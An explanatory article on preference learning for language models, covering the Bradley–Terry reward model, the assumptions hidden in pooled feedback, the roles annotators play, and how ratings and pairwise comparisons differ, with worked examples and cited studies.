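# Preference Learning When Feedback Is Not All of One Kind

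## What it means to treat feedback as one kind

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the judgements they make. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into a chatbot that answers requests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from comparisons of its behaviour instead of writing a score by hand. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made the method standard for language models.

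People give feedback by picking the better of two answers, scoring one answer from 1 to 5, pressing a thumbs-up button, correcting a bad answer or writing a good one as a demonstration. Training usually pools these judgements and fits one reward, a number for how good an answer is, as though every judgement were a noisy measurement of that number. Sometimes this is reasonable, but whether it is depends on assumptions that developers build into the training code and seldom write down.

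### From judgements to a trained model

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but the model also tends to reproduce harmful or biased speech from that text, as Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Developers therefore usually train it next to imitate good answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that imitation is not enough because good answers are expensive to write and there is no single correct answer to imitate for qualities such as tone or politeness. Comparing two candidate answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

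Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with that survey, describes several of the interfaces people use to judge outputs. In an early one from Anthropic, an annotator talked with the model and compared two possible replies on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse. For training, the researchers reduced each rating to a choice of winner. Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, adds a button for a tie. Chatbots in everyday use often collect only a thumbs up or down on a single reply.

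Developers then fit a reward model to these judgements. This is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that nobody has read, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a great deal of further training.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model has errors for the algorithm to exploit, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Call the strength of that penalty τ. Liu and colleagues give the best possible solution in closed form, and for two answers A and B to a prompt x it comes to this:

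odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / τ)

Here r is the reward. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and τ is 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.7. Both the size and the direction of the reward gap therefore matter.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this relation so that developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses τ times the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as the reward. DPO makes the same assumption about how people choose between two answers, so pooling those choices causes the same problems.

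### Turning a choice or a score into a reward

That assumption is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(β[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The rationality coefficient β measures how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they nearly always pick the answer with the higher reward. One way to derive the formula is to assume that people perceive each reward with some random error and pick the answer whose reward looks higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the logistic curve.

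With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the probability of choosing the better answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Out of 100 annotators, 73 choose A, the better answer, and 27 choose B. Under the model, those 27 want the same thing as the others but misperceived which answer was better.

To fit the reward, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

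This expression has no β because standard practice sets it to 1. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, a comparison that A won adds 0.31 to the training loss, and one that A lost adds 1.31. Each win pushes the two rewards apart with a gradient of size 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability of that outcome), and each defeat pulls them together with a gradient of size 0.73. These gradients balance when A has 73 wins and 27 defeats, so fitting produces the gap whose predicted win percentage matches the observed one.

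Real datasets seldom hold 100 judgements of one pair, however, and a single choice shows which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF must therefore infer the strength of a preference entirely by generalising across comparisons. The reward gap for one pair of answers depends on judgements of similar pairs, which may have come from quite different people working under different instructions.

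Ratings need another loss. The usual one is the squared error between the reward and the score s that the annotator gave:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

If the model predicts 3.2 for an answer y and the annotator gives it 4, the squared-error loss is 0.64. If one annotator gives 2 and another gives 4, the best prediction is 3. Squared error is appropriate when a score is the reward plus random error of constant size, and the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

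The two losses give r different meanings. A gap of 1 means one step on the annotator's scale under the rating loss, while under the Bradley–Terry loss it means the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being preferred. These gaps need not represent the same difference in quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers. They call the two data formats incompatible and note that an annotator may give two answers the same score and still prefer one.

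### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even a developer who collects nothing but comparisons, and any number of them, cannot recover the whole reward.

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to both does not change it, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains for the general case. In chatbot training, both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt can be shifted by a different constant without changing the predicted preferences. Rewards of 2 and 1 for two poems predict a 73% preference for the first, and so do 102 and 101. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot establish whether the worst poem is better or worse than the best answer to a medical question.

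This does no harm in training, because the constant drops out of the odds formula. DPO depends on the same cancellation. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) show in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that one term in its derivation is constant for each prompt, so it vanishes when the rewards of two answers to that prompt are subtracted. The constant does cause harm when somebody uses rewards across prompts, for instance by discarding every answer with a reward below 1.5, or mixes in ratings, which do fix a zero.

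Comparisons also don't determine the unit of reward, because they reveal only the judge's reliability, β, multiplied by the reward gap. The chance of choosing the better answer is 88% when β = 1 and the gap is 2, and also when β = 2 and the gap is 1. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish an unreliable judge of a large difference from a reliable judge of a small one.

If every judgement has the same β, this is again harmless, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving τ, which developers tune anyway. But suppose hurried users (β = 1) compare coding answers, careful specialists (β = 2) compare medical ones, and the true gap is 1 for both. The users pick the better answer 73% of the time and the specialists 88%. Code that assumes β = 1 throughout will fit a gap of 1 for coding and a gap of 2 for medicine. With τ = 1, training then multiplies the odds of the better coding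 answer by 2.7 and the odds of the better medical answer by 7.4, a difference that comes from who judged the answers and not from any decision to train more strongly on medicine.

Having both groups judge the same pairs would partly help, because the developer could then see that the specialists' log-odds are twice the users'. If the developer pooled the two groups in equal numbers, the better answer would win 81% of the time and the fitted gap would be 1.42, which is right for neither group. Keeping the groups apart avoids that mistake, but does not show whether the specialists perceive the same difference more reliably or care about it twice as much. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude in their survey that estimating β requires calibration, using judgements on a task where the developer already knows the reward.

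Recent methods get around the problem by adding a restriction. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of several qualities, and requiring the weights to add up to one fixes the unit. This is a sensible convention, like choosing metres over feet. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), β varies with the circumstances, and the method can separate it from the reward only because one component of β is fixed in advance. The theory in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own scale and proves that a single comparison cannot identify that scale. Most prompts in the paper's training data had only one pair of answers, so more data of the same sort would not have helped to identify it.

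### The four claims in a pooled loss

Now put everything together. To pool n comparisons, a developer multiplies their probabilities:

P(all judgements | r) = σ(gap 1) × σ(gap 2) × … × σ(gap n)

Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as choosing the r that maximises this product. Every judgement enters the product as a separate factor, with the same r and the same curve σ, and without its own β. Each of these is a substantive assumption about people that can be false.

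1. The judgements concern one quantity. This fails when a chatbot replies to somebody who has just lost a job, and one annotator marks the reply for its information about benefits while another marks it for kindness.
2. The developer knows the route from that quantity to the recorded answer. This fails when a user presses thumbs-down because the reply took forty seconds to arrive, and the training code counts it as a bad reply.
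3. The judgements share a scale and a level of noise. This fails when one annotator gives 5 out of 5 to any reply without a mistake in it and another has given a 5 twice in a year.
4. Given the reward, the judgements are independent. This fails when four annotators mark a joke as offensive, but three of them could see the first one's verdict on the screen.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In psychological testing these are different constructs, a construct being the quality that a question is meant to measure. Because the annotation form has a single word for all of them, the claim that feedback measures one quantity is the easiest to take for granted.

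The claim can also fail for a single person. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who holds several priorities at once and cannot always trade one against another. Their example is a runaway trolley that will kill either a thousand strangers or the person's mother. They prove that Bradley–Terry and related models correspond to the special case in which all the priorities reduce to one difference in score and all indecision reduces to noise. Outside that case, the fitted gap for a 50–50 record is zero whether the person finds two replies equally dull or is torn between a candid reply and a gentle one.

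The logistic (Bradley–Terry) curve that links rewards to answers is also a choice. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues lists a linear alternative, popular in theoretical work, under which a reward gap of 1 makes the better answer certain to win, whereas the logistic curve gives it a 73% chance. Both curves rule out stable cycles, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi note that real preferences do form such cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. The logistic curve is still at least a serious candidate for deliberate comparisons by paid annotators. Extending it to thumbs-up clicks needs an argument, because a click also depends on whether the user bothers to give feedback. Other forms of feedback need their own observation models (formulas for the probability of each possible judgement).

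The users and specialists in the example did not share a scale. Liu and colleagues describe the shared scale as an implicit assumption that all annotators have the same preference mechanism. One reason to doubt this assumption is that crowdworkers and experts who judged the same items in *Whose Gold?* (2026) disagreed substantially. When the pool includes ratings as well as comparisons, the developer also has to reconcile their scales. *MAVRL* (2026) raises this difficulty about methods that learn from each type separately and then combine the results.

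Statisticians normally include independence in the Bradley–Terry model, as *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) does. To see the effect of wrongly assuming it, suppose the developer is weighing two possibilities, that the joke is worse than the alternative reply by a gap of 1 or better by the same gap. One honest verdict against the joke multiplies the odds that it is worse by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. Four independent verdicts multiply them by 55. If three of the four are copies, the right figure is still 2.7, so the pooled loss overstates the evidence twentyfold.

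Hiding other people's verdicts is the obvious remedy, and *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends it. The paper also warns that high accuracy does not guarantee independent errors, and that language models from one family are more likely to make the same mistakes. Lambert reports that many teams now replace human judgements with AI ones. If those judgements come from one family of models, ten of them may provide far less evidence than ten independent ones.

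How much harm pooling does when a claim is false depends on the claim. If two groups of annotators share a reward and differ only in β, the better answer still wins most of the pooled votes on any pair that both groups judge, so the developer gets the direction of the gap right but its size wrong. If the groups are judging different quantities, even the direction can depend on how many annotators of each sort the developer hired. Collecting more judgements from the same mixture makes the estimate more precise but corrects neither error.

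Pooling can still make sense. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the usual model is a reasonable approximation when annotators understand the question the same way, hold stable views about it and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. That seems right, because if one reply to a question about train times gives the times and the other is gibberish, almost any annotator will choose the same reply in almost any format. Pooling causes problems mainly when the replies are close in quality or the choice depends on the annotator's values.

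### Different values or different questions

Annotators can disagree for two quite different reasons. The first is that they understand the question in the same way but value different things, which is disagreement within one kind of feedback. Suppose the form asks, "Which reply would you rather receive?", and shows a long reply and a short one. An annotator who likes detail picks the long reply, while one who likes brevity picks the short one.

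Now suppose the form asks which reply to the person who lost a job is more helpful. One annotator picks the more informative reply and the other picks the more comforting one. They might still agree about which reply is more informative and which is more comforting. Their choices differ in kind because they answered different questions.

The two situations look the same in the data, with one vote each way and a fitted gap of zero. But Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that real differences in values may justify personalising the model, whereas differences in interpretation are a reason to fix the question. Asking each annotator again will not distinguish the two situations, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer each time.

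Vague instructions produce unintended differences of kind, a result Coyne calls fragmentation. The InstructGPT instructions were to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not specify whether annotators should judge by the company's policy, the community's standards or their own. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible, but Coyne offers no experiment to test it.

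Judgements belong to one kind when annotators answer the same question, in the same format and the same role, and when the judgements arise from the annotators' values in the same way. Two sets of comparisons collected on identical screens can be of different kinds if one set of annotators was applying company policy and the other was reporting personal taste.

Disagreement over what a question means can't always be cleanly separated from disagreement over values. Someone may read "helpful" as "comforting" because they value comfort, and Ghafouri and colleagues observe that annotators weigh the trade-offs inside such words according to their values. A rough check is to replace the vague question with several narrow ones and see how much disagreement remains, since what remains is more likely to reflect a difference in values than confusion over the question. This check requires new answers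 from annotators, so a developer who has only old labels cannot run it.

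## Deciding what an annotator's answer stands for

Narrower questions can clarify what "helpful" means, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the answers. When an annotator marks an output as offensive, the developer might treat that as a guess at what the company's own staff would think, as evidence of how other people react, or as a vote on what the system may do. Coyne argues that these are separate roles, that developers seldom state in published projects which one they intend, and that the choice affects almost every later decision about the data.

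### Three roles

Annotators who *extend* the designers' judgement apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to read. A good answer is the one the designers would have given. If the designers read the case and disagree, they can overrule the annotator.

Annotators who supply *evidence* can be right when the designers are wrong. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive.

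When annotators have *authority*, their answers give the designers a reason to act whether or not those answers are correct, somewhat as a legislature's vote does. Coyne doesn't think taking a labelling job is enough to acquire this standing. The annotators must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the designers must consent to follow them. One objection is that a company can't be under the authority of annotators when it pays them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies which then constrain them. The comparison helps, but a company can dissolve its panel at any time, whereas an agency usually has the protection of a statute.

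Coyne's practical recommendations for each role come to this:

| Role | Whom to recruit | Sample question | How to validate | How to aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own labels; agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
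| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Avoid both of those checks | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Avoid both of those checks | A rule with its own moral justification |

The validation advice is easy to ignore because labelling projects measure agreement out of habit. Agreement is reassuring when ten pharmacists are judging a dose, but if ten people meant to represent a divided public all agree, the developer should suspect the sample. A better check in that case would be to ask a second random sample the same question and see whether the percentages are similar.

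### Ten annotators, seven to three

Suppose ten annotators read the same output and seven call it offensive.

Under extension, the split means that some annotators have misjudged the designers. The designers can settle the matter by reading the output, and if they agree with the three, that answer stands. A majority vote is a convenience for outputs that no designer will read.

Now suppose offensiveness were a matter of fact, such as whether the output contains a word from a published list of slurs. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, errors are independent and the developer starts at even odds, the seven are very probably right. Three votes on each side cancel, and the remaining four raise the odds to (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The developer can treat the three as mistaken.

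A majority vote is easiest to justify here. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. The result requires that a correct answer exists, that judges do better than chance and that their errors are independent. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35% of the time.

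OpenAI's researchers saw a smaller gain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Taking the most common answer from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, whereas independent errors would have raised it to about 81%. Shared mistakes or comparisons that everybody finds hard could explain the shortfall. The researchers were also an inconsistent standard, agreeing with one another only 73% of the time. This rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so to some extent they formed their shared judgement through discussion.

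If the ten annotators are a random sample of a community and each reports a personal reaction, a seven-to-three split gives a rough estimate that 70% of the community would take offence, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 89%. The three who disagree are part of the finding, so recording only "offensive" would lose the percentage the developer wanted to know.

Coyne's table of recommendations obscures how the wording matters here. "Do you find this offensive?" and "Would most people find this offensive?" both ask about the community, but the second has a yes-or-no answer. A majority vote is reasonable for the second question, but the 70% is not an estimate of how many people are offended. All seven annotators could be right that most people would take offence even if only 51% would.

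Under authority, the vote decides what the system may do, and somebody has to set the voting rule beforehand. Seven votes out of ten would pass a two-thirds threshold but not a three-quarters one. Coyne starts from simple majority rule and notes that it is easier to accept when the losers have a chance to win on other questions. That reason doesn't apply if the same three people lose every time. Ten people are also a very small sample of the public. If the public were evenly divided, a random panel of ten would still produce at least seven votes for "offensive" 17% of the time.

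The same choice arises when annotators compare outputs. If seven of ten prefer A to B, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all ten votes gives a reward gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85. If the developer first replaces the votes with a single label, "A wins", the loss for that pair keeps falling however large the gap grows. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, describes how training then rewards a model equally for decisive choices whether annotators mostly agreed or not.

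With more than two outputs, the aggregation method can change which one comes first. Suppose six annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by six votes to four, so majority labels put it first. But B gets four votes out of ten against A and all ten against C, an average of 70%, while A averages 60%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks replies by this average when annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward can take any value, so it would put B first. A is the majority's favourite, while B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. Under authority, choosing between them is a political decision, and a developer can easily make it by accident when writing a data-cleaning script.

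### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI had a practical reason to want annotators who agreed with its researchers. In a 2019 project that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, researchers choosing the best of four outputs agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the paid annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Random choice would have produced 25% agreement.

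Coyne classes the later InstructGPT study as extension, quoting the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) supports this, at least for how annotators were selected. The researchers ranked outputs and flagged sensitive text themselves, then compared each candidate's answers with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tasks. They also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts and asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for.

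Coyne seems to misread the flagging test as a lapse into the evidence role. The researchers scored that test against their own labels. Coyne's description fits only the question about cultural groups.

The quotation is also less sweeping in context. It is the second of four caveats about whose preferences the model had learned. The others concern the annotators, the customers who supplied prompts, and how unrepresentative those customers were. The researchers asked annotators to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had wanted, so the annotators were not simply applying the researchers' taste.

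Coyne's complaint about vague instructions also needs qualifying. The sentence Coyne quotes, about making outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless", comes from the instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations. Those instructions also define each word with examples and explain how to weigh the three qualities against each other. Annotators should usually put truth and harmlessness first, but may favour a much more helpful output that is only slightly less truthful or harmless if the stakes are low. In borderline cases they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This guidance makes the qualities much clearer, but it doesn't settle whose standpoint to judge from, so an annotator still has to combine a stranger's intentions, the researchers' definitions and a personal preference.

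During training, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first. A developer who later pooled the training and evaluation judgements would be mixing two kinds of feedback. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator judge most comparisons. Where annotators would have split seven to three, the data would therefore usually contain a single vote, with a 30% chance that it came from the minority.

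Coyne reads Anthropic's study of the same year as a case in which annotators' answers serve as evidence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They selected workers for the quality of their writing and conversations rather than for agreement with researchers, which turned out to be only about 63%. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

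The appendix shows that workers did receive some guidance. They could open a page of worked examples with verdicts, including "a terrible response" for an invented air fare, and the researchers discussed difficult cases with regular workers on Slack. The researchers had considered the usual method of checking workers' answers against their own labels, but found it hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. When workers reviewed each other's conversations instead, those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. The researchers left out such checks because of these practical problems and because they trusted the workers. Only about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers made their selection.

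Coyne is right about Anthropic's stated aim, but the study contains more extension than the quotation suggests. The two projects also differ in a way that Coyne's categories don't cover. Anthropic's workers wrote their own requests and judged whether the replies helped *them*, while OpenAI's annotators were mostly guessing what someone else had wanted.

### Conflicting roles

Coyne names three ways a project can go wrong by confusing the roles. *Self-defeat* means parts of the process work against each other, as when a developer recruits people to report community standards and then drops those who disagree with the designers. Coyne sees a mild case in Anthropic's Slack channel, but allows that it may have been necessary. Calling the air fare example even a mild case seems harsh, since telling workers that the model cannot look up live prices informs their judgement without replacing it.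 It would be more damaging for the researchers to rule on what counts as harmful.

*Fragmentation*, the mixture of standards that vague instructions produce, is one form of self-defeat. *Misattribution* occurs when a developer publicly misdescribes the process. Coyne considers this especially serious because it can shift blame. A company might defend a harmful output by saying that the public's representatives chose it, when its own staff had picked the representatives and corrected their answers.

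OpenAI's recent consultation shows how a developer can avoid the problem. OpenAI asked members of the public to rank answers by their own preference, and compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to the higher-level rules. In Coyne's terms, the participants were giving evidence about public opinion and had no authority over OpenAI, and OpenAI was open about this.

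Of these roles, evidence and authority combine best. A jury's verdict, for example, can deserve respect both because juries tend to get things right and because of how the court selected the jurors. Authority and extension never combine, in Coyne's view, because choosing and correcting annotators to match the designers removes the independence that authority needs. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when the designers themselves want to follow an outside standard, such as medical fact or local opinion. Annotators then serve the designers best by tracking that standard. InstructGPT arguably fits this exception, because the researchers wanted annotators to extend their wish to satisfy the user.

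### Does the role change the answer?

If annotators gave the same answers whatever their role, much of this would matter only for how a developer interprets the data. Coyne leaves whether role changes the answers to future experiments, but two earlier studies come close to testing it.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

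| Question and guidance | Agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking annotators about official criteria instead of their personal feelings made almost no difference until they also received detailed guidelines. A phrase such as "company policy" may therefore not be enough to create the extension role, because annotators who don't know the policy will probably fall back on their own views.

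Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people's verdicts can depend on which question they are asked. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs and a code for forum comments. Some participants said whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content, and the researchers worked out from the answers whether it broke the rule. Others saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, with 20 participants per item in each condition. The share of participants whose answers implied a violation differed between conditions by about 10 to 20 percentage points on average, and people were generally more lenient when they judged the violation directly. Giving the first group more context did not remove the difference, and models trained on the feature labels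 found too many violations.

A fall of 20 points would turn the seven-to-three split into five to five. But on forum comments, the closest of the four settings to chatbot text, the average fall was under 8 points. The participants were also applying a rule that somebody else had written, and none acted as a representative of the public. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, rewording shifted the scores for one of two prompts, but the survey did not vary the annotator's role either. Nobody seems to have run the direct test, which would randomly assign people to Coyne's different roles and have them judge the same chatbot answers.

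Developers can at least tell annotators what role to answer in. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers told 3,603 annotators in five countries to rely only on their own opinions, not on an external rubric. That instruction suits a study of what people prefer, but it would be a poor way to check whether a dose of medicine is correct.

### Separate pipelines and how to weigh them

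Since different questions call for different roles, Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separable qualities and giving each its own annotators, instructions, checks and method of aggregation. Experts would judge factual accuracy, and a sample of the community would report what it finds offensive. The company could decide on tone, because it owns the product. A representative panel would decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

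In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. They found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, which is a good argument for keeping the questions apart. But they then trained a single reward model on a mixture. Their main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness ones, and the proportions mattered more for smaller models. The number of comparisons of each kind acted as a weight, although no annotator had said how much each quality should count.

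Separate pipelines don't remove this problem. A developer with one reward for accuracy and another for offensiveness still has to decide what to do when they conflict, whichever technique combines them. Coyne replies that any single reward already weights such qualities implicitly, so the difficulty isn't unique to separate pipelines. Coyne adds that the designers, people with relevant evidence or a representative panel could decide how to weigh the qualities.

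The first reply is correct but limited. An annotator who judges a whole answer can weigh its qualities case by case, as OpenAI's instructions required when they made the trade-off depend on the stakes. Separate pipelines lose information about how annotators weigh those qualities in each case, unless the developer collects it again. The second reply still requires somebody to choose who sets the weights, and at present that is the developer. This isn't a fatal objection, since every institution has founders, but a panel's authority still rests on a decision the panel didn't make.

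Developers can ask people directly how much different criteria should count. In a follow-up to its consultation, OpenAI asked participants to rate six criteria for a response from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether the response should meet or avoid the criterion, and the size showed how much the participant cared. The average ratings could serve as weights, but only if one person's 8 means the same as another's.

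## Choosing between ratings and comparisons

OpenAI's participants gave each criterion a numerical rating, but most preference data for chatbots consists of choices between two answers. Ratings and choices capture different information and can even lead to different conclusions about which answer is better. A developer choosing between them needs to know what information each format omits and how often their results conflict.

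### What each format records

A rating places one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. It shows the developer roughly how good the answer is, so two useless answers can both get a 1 and two excellent ones can both get a 7. Ratings record small differences poorly, because an annotator with only seven numbers has to give many answers the same one. They also depend on how the annotator applies the scale at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

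A comparison records which of two answers is better. The annotator doesn't have to decide what a 5 means, and can register a difference too small to change a score. But a comparison doesn't record how good either answer is or how much better the winner is. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly, since five answers to one prompt need only five ratings but form ten pairs.

Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and sometimes keep ratings as extra information. Annotators often record a comparison on a relative scale, where 1 might mean that A is much better, 3 a tie and 5 that B is much better. This is still a comparison, because the number describes a pair of answers. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) lists well-known projects that collected feedback on scales of 3 to 19 points. Developers often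 then keep only which answer was preferred and discard how strongly, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale.

Other developers start from ratings and turn them into comparisons. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, developers paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Language models acting as judges can also score answers or compare them, as Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*.

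Reducing a graded answer to a winner loses information. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions about abortion might cluster at the two extremes while opinions about traffic stay near the middle. There is also some evidence that the stated strength of a preference predicts whether people will make the same choice again. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their comparisons after three days, and picked the same side 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better" but 59% if they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 repeats, that difference could be due to chance.

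### What the 60% disagreement consists of

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is the best-known test of whether ratings and comparisons agree. The researchers collected ratings from 1 to 7 on single answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and comparisons between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. Judges in both formats had the same guidance, which was to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective view. Human annotators judged 500 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000.

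The researchers then converted the ratings into an order. If answer A had a 5 and answer B a 4, they counted A as the winner, and if both had a 5 they counted a tie. The results fall into three groups:

| Result for a pair | Human annotators | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

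The paper's headline result is that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs (59.4% for people and 58.0% for the AI judge, although the introduction swaps the two figures). Most of these pairs were tied in one format and had a winner in the other. This is much less worrying than the 60% figure suggests, because two answers that differ slightly can easily get the same score on a seven-point scale. Rounding may have created more ties. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers rounded the average of three people's ratings to a whole number, and if they did so here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5.

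The serious problem is pairs where ratings and comparisons give opposite winners. These were only 14.2% of the pairs judged by humans, but only 41.5% of pairs had a winner in both formats, and among those the winners differed 34% of the time. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was 38%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so on these pairs the winner in one format only weakly predicted the winner in the other.

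It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement comes from the format, because thirteen people gave the ratings and thirteen different people made the comparisons. People also disagree when they use the same format. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring rule applied to the table gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the between-format figure combines three people's answers on both sides, which should remove some noise. Still, they suggest that ordinary disagreement between annotators could account for much of the disagreement between formats.

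In the AI results, one model gave both kinds of feedback, which avoids the problem of using different people for each. But the researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for each comparison twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Partly for that reason, nearly half of its comparisons ended as ties. GPT-4 did somewhat better in a much smaller check, with 50% inconsistency.

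Conflicts were more common when the two answers had similar ratings. Among pairs judged by humans that had a winner in both formats, the average rating gap was 1.58 points when the winners matched and 1.28 when they didn't. This difference is fairly small, so a developer couldn't remove the conflicts just by dropping pairs with a small rating gap.

### Training on one format and evaluating with the other

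Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of format affects the finished system. They had too little human data for training, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-64. Judges then compared the selected answers with those from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

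When people judged by comparison, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Using a reward model trained on ratings to choose the answer raised this to 39.2%, and using one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated each answer separately and the higher score counted as a win, the model trained on ratings raised the win rate more, by 5.0 percentage points compared with 4.3 for the model trained on comparisons.

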